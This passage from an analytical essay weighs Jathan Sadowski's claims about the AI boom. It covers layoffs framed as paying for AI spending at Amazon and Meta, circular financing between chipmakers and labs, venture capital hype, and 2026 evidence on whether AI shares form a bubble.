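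The evidence on control consists mostly of examples. In one that Crane describes from the book, a company employs a team to train a chatbot to imitate them, but the chatbot goes wrong and the staff have to imitate it. Scherer argues that companies also use the threat of replacement to make people accept harder work, lower pay and less security. Scherer adds that some companies that claimed to have replaced workers later quietly rehired them or took on gig workers. The threat can work as long as workers believe it, even if the software is ineffective. Nobody seems to have measured how often employers make such threats.

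### Cutting staff to pay for AI

The claim that layoffs help to pay for AI has the clearest support from an employer. In the November 2025 episode *Bring the Pain*, Sadowski and Ongweso (2025) discussed layoffs at Amazon and Meta. They argued that companies were gutting their labour costs because they needed to keep "over-investing" in capital expenditure, here mainly data centres, chips and power supply. The argument belongs to both hosts, whose views the episode's description doesn't separate.

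Amazon gave inconsistent explanations for its job cuts. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that efficiency gains from AI would mean fewer employees. When the company cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October, its head of personnel, Beth Galetti, described AI as transformative in a memo reported by Quartz and said Amazon needed fewer layers of management. Two days after the announcement, Jassy told investors that the cuts were not really financial and "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least" (Fortune, 2025). He attributed them to culture. Amazon (2026) announced about 16,000 further cuts in January and again spoke of layers and bureaucracy. None of these statements confirms what the hosts said, and Jassy directly denied it.

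Meta was a poor example at the time because the roughly 600 jobs it had cut were all in its AI unit. It had spared a new group that included many of its most highly paid recruits. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) quotes a memo in which Alexandr Wang wrote that a smaller team would need "fewer conversations" to make a decision.

Six months later the hosts' explanation fitted Meta much better. In April 2026 the company said it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff, and leave 6,000 positions unfilled. Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026) reported that the cuts were partly meant to offset AI spending. Zuckerberg then told employees that the company had two major costs, "compute infrastructure and people-oriented things", and that spending more on one left less for the other. He also denied that efficiency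 from AI tools was driving the layoffs, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Meta employees the layoffs are about capex, not AI productivity*. The same article reports that Oracle cut up to 30,000 jobs in March to fund its own AI infrastructure.

Zuckerberg may have preferred this explanation because it alarms staff less than hearing that software can do their jobs. Even if each of the 8,000 employees cost Meta $500,000 a year, dismissing them would save only $4 billion, or about 3% of the $125 billion or more that Meta planned to invest in 2026. That can't pay for the data centres, but it can reduce their effect on profits. Meta had reason to want that, since its shares had just fallen 9% on the news that it would spend even more.

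## Why investors keep paying, and whether it is a bubble

The money for data centres comes mostly from profits, lenders and investors. Sadowski explains why it keeps coming across his interview with Hendrix, his Futurism essay and his social media posts. He argues that suppliers, rather than customers, drive the spending on AI, and that promises about the future sustain it. He also argues that the eventual earnings won't justify the spending, which would make the boom a speculative bubble, and that the damage will spread to the wider economy when the bubble bursts.

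The first two premises could be true of a boom that pays off in the end, so his case for a bubble depends mostly on the third.

### Suppliers and customers

Sadowski told Hendrix in January 2025 that AI "is supply-driven, not demand-driven". He cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that close to $1 trillion would go into data centres, power grids and other AI infrastructure over the next few years, and said consumer demand was nowhere near that level. In his account, the pressure to adopt AI comes from the companies that build it and from management consultants, who warn clients that they will be left behind.

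The Goldman Sachs figure now looks low. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, October 2026) reported that for 2026 Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total for the two years is as much as $1.15 trillion, although some of it is unrelated to AI.

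But demand has grown very quickly. OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) was about $5.5 billion in December 2024, just before Sadowski gave the interview. It was about $50 billion by the end of November 2026, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (Fortune, December 2026). EconoFact notes that people and firms took up chatbots much faster than earlier kinds of computing. Demand still falls far short of the investment, as Sadowski claimed, but it would be wrong to conclude from his remarks that few people would pay for AI.

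Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors in October 2025 that the company had expected to catch up with demand for its cloud services but had not, and that it would be short of capacity until at least the middle of 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody asked for the data centres. However, Microsoft also reported in January 2026 that about 45% of its $625 billion in contracted future business came from OpenAI, which loses money and relies on investors to pay its bills. The shortage shows that AI labs want computing power, but it is weaker evidence that the labs' own customers will ever pay enough to cover the cost.

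### Circular financing

Some of the demand is even less independent, because the seller supplies the buyer's money. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI lab, and the lab spends all of it on the chipmaker's chips, which cost $4 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in revenue and $6 billion in gross profit, though no outside customer has paid anything. It now has $4 billion less cash and owns a share of the lab. If the lab later earns a lot from its users, that share may be a very good investment, but if the lab fails, the chipmaker has given away chips that cost $4 billion to make.

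The stock market can magnify the effect. If shareholders value the chipmaker at 30 times its annual profit and mistake the $6 billion for a lasting gain, they will add $180 billion to its market value.

Carmakers finance their buyers every day, and there is nothing improper about a seller doing so. But someone who borrows to buy a car usually has wages to repay the loan, whereas the lab is counting on income it doesn't have yet. In September 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced a plan of this general kind to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems.

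Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the industry's revenue is circular. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Most ChatGPT subscription revenue is not circular, so OpenAI's revenue is a better guide to real demand than Nvidia's.

### Cloud companies as landlords

Sadowski's account of rent suggests another reason for suppliers to promote AI. Crane explains that Sadowski's book treats "the cloud" as physical property with landlords. Sadowski does not appear to have applied this idea to cloud companies that earn money from loss-making AI labs, so applying it to them is an inference from his theory.

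If a lab collects $5 billion from users, raises another $5 billion from investors and rents computing power from a cloud company for $8 billion, it loses at least $3 billion, but the cloud company is paid in full. The cloud company can therefore profit from AI before the lab does, as long as investors keep covering the lab's losses.

The landlord comparison has limits, because cloud companies are still constructing the buildings they rent out, at enormous cost and in competition with one another. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that the boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning their operations bring in less cash than they invest. Cloud companies also often own shares in the labs that rent from them, as Microsoft does in OpenAI. If investors stopped paying the labs' bills, such a company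 would lose both its rent and much of the value of its stake in the labs at once.

### Clapping for Tinkerbell

Sadowski says the Tinkerbell effect keeps investors paying. He names it after the fairy in *Peter Pan*, who begs for louder applause when she starts to fade. The Futurism essay calls this the best analogy for what fuels the AI boom and how it might end. beSpacific excerpts the essay, and Tech Won't Save Us' *How to See Tech Like a Luddite* credits it to Sadowski. The analogy implies that companies should make bigger promises as confidence weakens, but that would be hard to test because they also promise more when their technology improves.

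Sadowski's more academic version of the idea is the "business of expectations", a phrase from a 2010 paper by the sociologists Neil Pollock and Robin Williams. The paper is about industry analysts such as Gartner, who make a living by predicting which technologies will succeed. Companies buy the predictions and then the technologies, so a forecast can help bring about the success it predicts. Sadowski gives management consultants a similar role.

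The Tinkerbell comparison is a poor fit for a company that uses promises to gain time, as Sadowski says AI companies do. Tinkerbell always needs applause, but a company can use the money it raises from hopeful investors to build a product that people will pay for even if they have no faith in the company. A coding tool that fixes bugs works even for a user who thinks AI is a fraud. The Tinkerbell effect therefore describes share prices better than software, though the title of Sadowski's essay, which ends "It Only Works If We Believe in It", does not distinguish between them.

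Venture capital funds can make money from other investors' belief in a start-up, even if it has no earnings. Suppose a fund buys a tenth of a start-up for $10 million, which values the company at $100 million. If excitement about AI leads the next investors to value it at $1 billion, the fund's stake is worth close to $100 million, and the fund may be able to sell it before the company makes a profit. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, has said that this business model "needs to be understood as requiring hype" (Jacobin's *Don’t Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025)).

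Sadowski goes further than Whittaker. According to Crane, Sadowski argues that the US government deliberately built up venture capital after the Second World War to move state-funded technology into private hands, and that investors count on laws and tax breaks to limit their losses. In Forelle's summary, Sadowski considers the results a "nearly absolute failure" to deliver technological progress. That is an exaggeration, because although plenty of venture funds lose money, venture investors backed Google and Amazon when both were small.

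Some investors keep paying even though they suspect a bubble. Two AI venture investors, Cathy Gao of Sapphire Ventures and Steve Jang of Kindred Ventures, discussed the possibility at a conference in December 2025. *Top AI investors say maybe it’s a bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported their view as "bubbles are good for innovation". An investor who thinks this way does not need to believe in AI's promises, only that other people will keep believing in them for a while.

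By 2026, however, venture capital can't explain most of the spending. Established companies are paying for the data centres out of their profits and, increasingly, by borrowing. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice as much as in 2025. Bondholders get a fixed return however well AI does, so they have much less reason than a venture fund to gamble on promises about its future. They may be relying on these companies' existing advertising and retail businesses.

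### Whether earnings can catch up

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, November 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), so it was spending about $2.10 for every dollar it received.

In November 2025, JP Morgan analysts estimated that the AI industry as a whole would need about $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely, to earn a 10% return on the AI investment they expected through 2030. Spending plans have grown since then, so the same calculation might well give a higher number today.

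OpenAI's $50 billion is about a thirteenth of the $650 billion. If its revenue kept tripling every year, OpenAI alone would pass that figure in less than two and a half years. The growth figures are therefore serious evidence against Sadowski's claim to Hendrix that there was "no feasible business model". Other companies also sell AI, and some of the return will never appear as AI revenue. Meta, for example, can use AI to sell more advertising.

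The reply depends on continued growth, which may be slowing. OpenAI's annualised revenue barely changed in the two months to the end of November, according to Fortune, though the company says it is "rapidly growing". On 4 December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets for the fourth quarter. Two flat months do not show that growth has stopped, but they are important because the case for the investment assumes several more years of extraordinary growth.

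Some of the industry's backers argue that sufficiently powerful AI will raise productivity so much that today's costs will look trivial. The economist Servaas Storm describes this as a bet that ever larger models will lead to superintelligence and that the profits will repay the capital expenditure, and he expects it to fail.

### The evidence for a bubble

In November 2026, researchers at Cambridge and London Business School published an estimate of a 97% probability that AI shares had been in a bubble in September, which looks like strong support for Sadowski. Their figure for the period before the dot-com crash was 94%. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, they used language models to read about 796,000 articles from *The Economist*, then scored the roughly 468,000 that discussed financial markets in substance for signs of speculation.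 They compared the scores with 22 past bubbles in ten countries and fed them into three statistical models.

The 97% estimate comes from only one of the three models. The other two gave about 40%, according to Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026), a Swedish summary written by AI. Even 40% is well above the historical average, but the wide gap means the estimate depends heavily on the choice of model.

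The news coverage behind the index is also prone to false alarms. CFi.CN's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026) reports that journalists' tone implied, on average, a 20% chance of a major crash within six months, but crashes followed 5.7% of the time. The researchers deal with this by checking whether the press is more worried than usual. CFi.CN adds that the index picked up the signal in 74% of bubble periods, but that figure doesn't show how often its warnings were right, because an index that also gave warnings in many quiet years could score just as well. Since the index measures what journalists write, it also can't provide much independent confirmation of a worry they already share.

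Share prices have also been falling. In late November, Nvidia was about 48% below its peak, according to CFi.CN. On 4 December it dropped nearly 8% more after the report about OpenAI's targets and another that Nvidia might delay a regulatory filing (Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026)). A market that reacts so sharply to a rumour about one company's sales does resemble Sadowski's nervous audience. But not every fall has reflected a loss of faith in AI. Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reports that the sell-off in early November came after voters in the US midterm elections backed limits on data centres.

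The economist Dambisa Moyo, in *Are we in a financial bubble*, expects the bubble to deflate rather than burst. She argues that the dot-com boom was full of start-ups that turned out to be worthless, whereas the AI boom centres on companies such as Nvidia and Alphabet, which have established revenues. Her argument is persuasive for Alphabet, which would still have its search business if AI disappointed, but weaker for Nvidia, whose revenue comes largely from other companies' spending on AI.

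A bubble can form around a useful technology, so none of this settles whether AI is useful. In Britain in the 1840s, investors put large sums into railways, and Parliament approved far more lines than companies built. By 1850 railway shares had lost roughly two-thirds of their value. The trains kept running, and the network was about three times as long as before the mania. The investment firm GMO (2026) finds the same sequence in electricity, radio and the internet: a visibly important invention, euphoria, over-investment and decline.

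So the progress of AI models doesn't refute Sadowski's forecast, and a crash wouldn't show that he was right about what the models can do. The railway comparison is also of limited comfort to AI investors, because Victorian track stayed useful for decades after its first owners had lost their money, whereas an AI chip can be outdated within a few years. If the customers arrive late, much of the equipment bought for them will need replacing.

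### What a fall would do to everyone else

In October 2025 Sadowski posted forecasts that the end of the boom would harm the economy. One post appears to link to an article that Morningstar also ran as *The AI bubble is 17 times the size of the dot-com frenzy*. The analyst behind the headline number estimated how much capital low interest rates had misdirected, and included housing, offices, NFTs and venture capital in the total, so the number is not a measure of AI.

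One better reason to worry is that shareholders who feel poorer spend less. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* puts seven technology companies at about 37% of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies. If those seven lost half their value and nothing else changed, the index would fall by more than 18%. Another reason is that building data centres has accounted for a significant share of recent US economic growth, and that contribution would disappear if construction stopped.

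Debt could make either problem much worse. When the dot-com bubble burst, the losses fell mainly on shareholders, and the US recession that followed was mild. The housing crash of 2008 did far more damage because banks and households had borrowed so much. The Bank of England warns that the way companies finance AI is linking parts of the financial system more closely, making trouble in one part increasingly likely to spread to others.

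It also reports that this has hardly happened yet. AI investment has supported global growth, and spillovers between markets have been limited despite swings in share prices. Sadowski's last premise is still a forecast, and he has given no date for it. Meanwhile, companies are taking on more obligations that they would still owe if he is right. According to a Bloomberg count cited by The Next Web, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October, some of it on 30-year leases.
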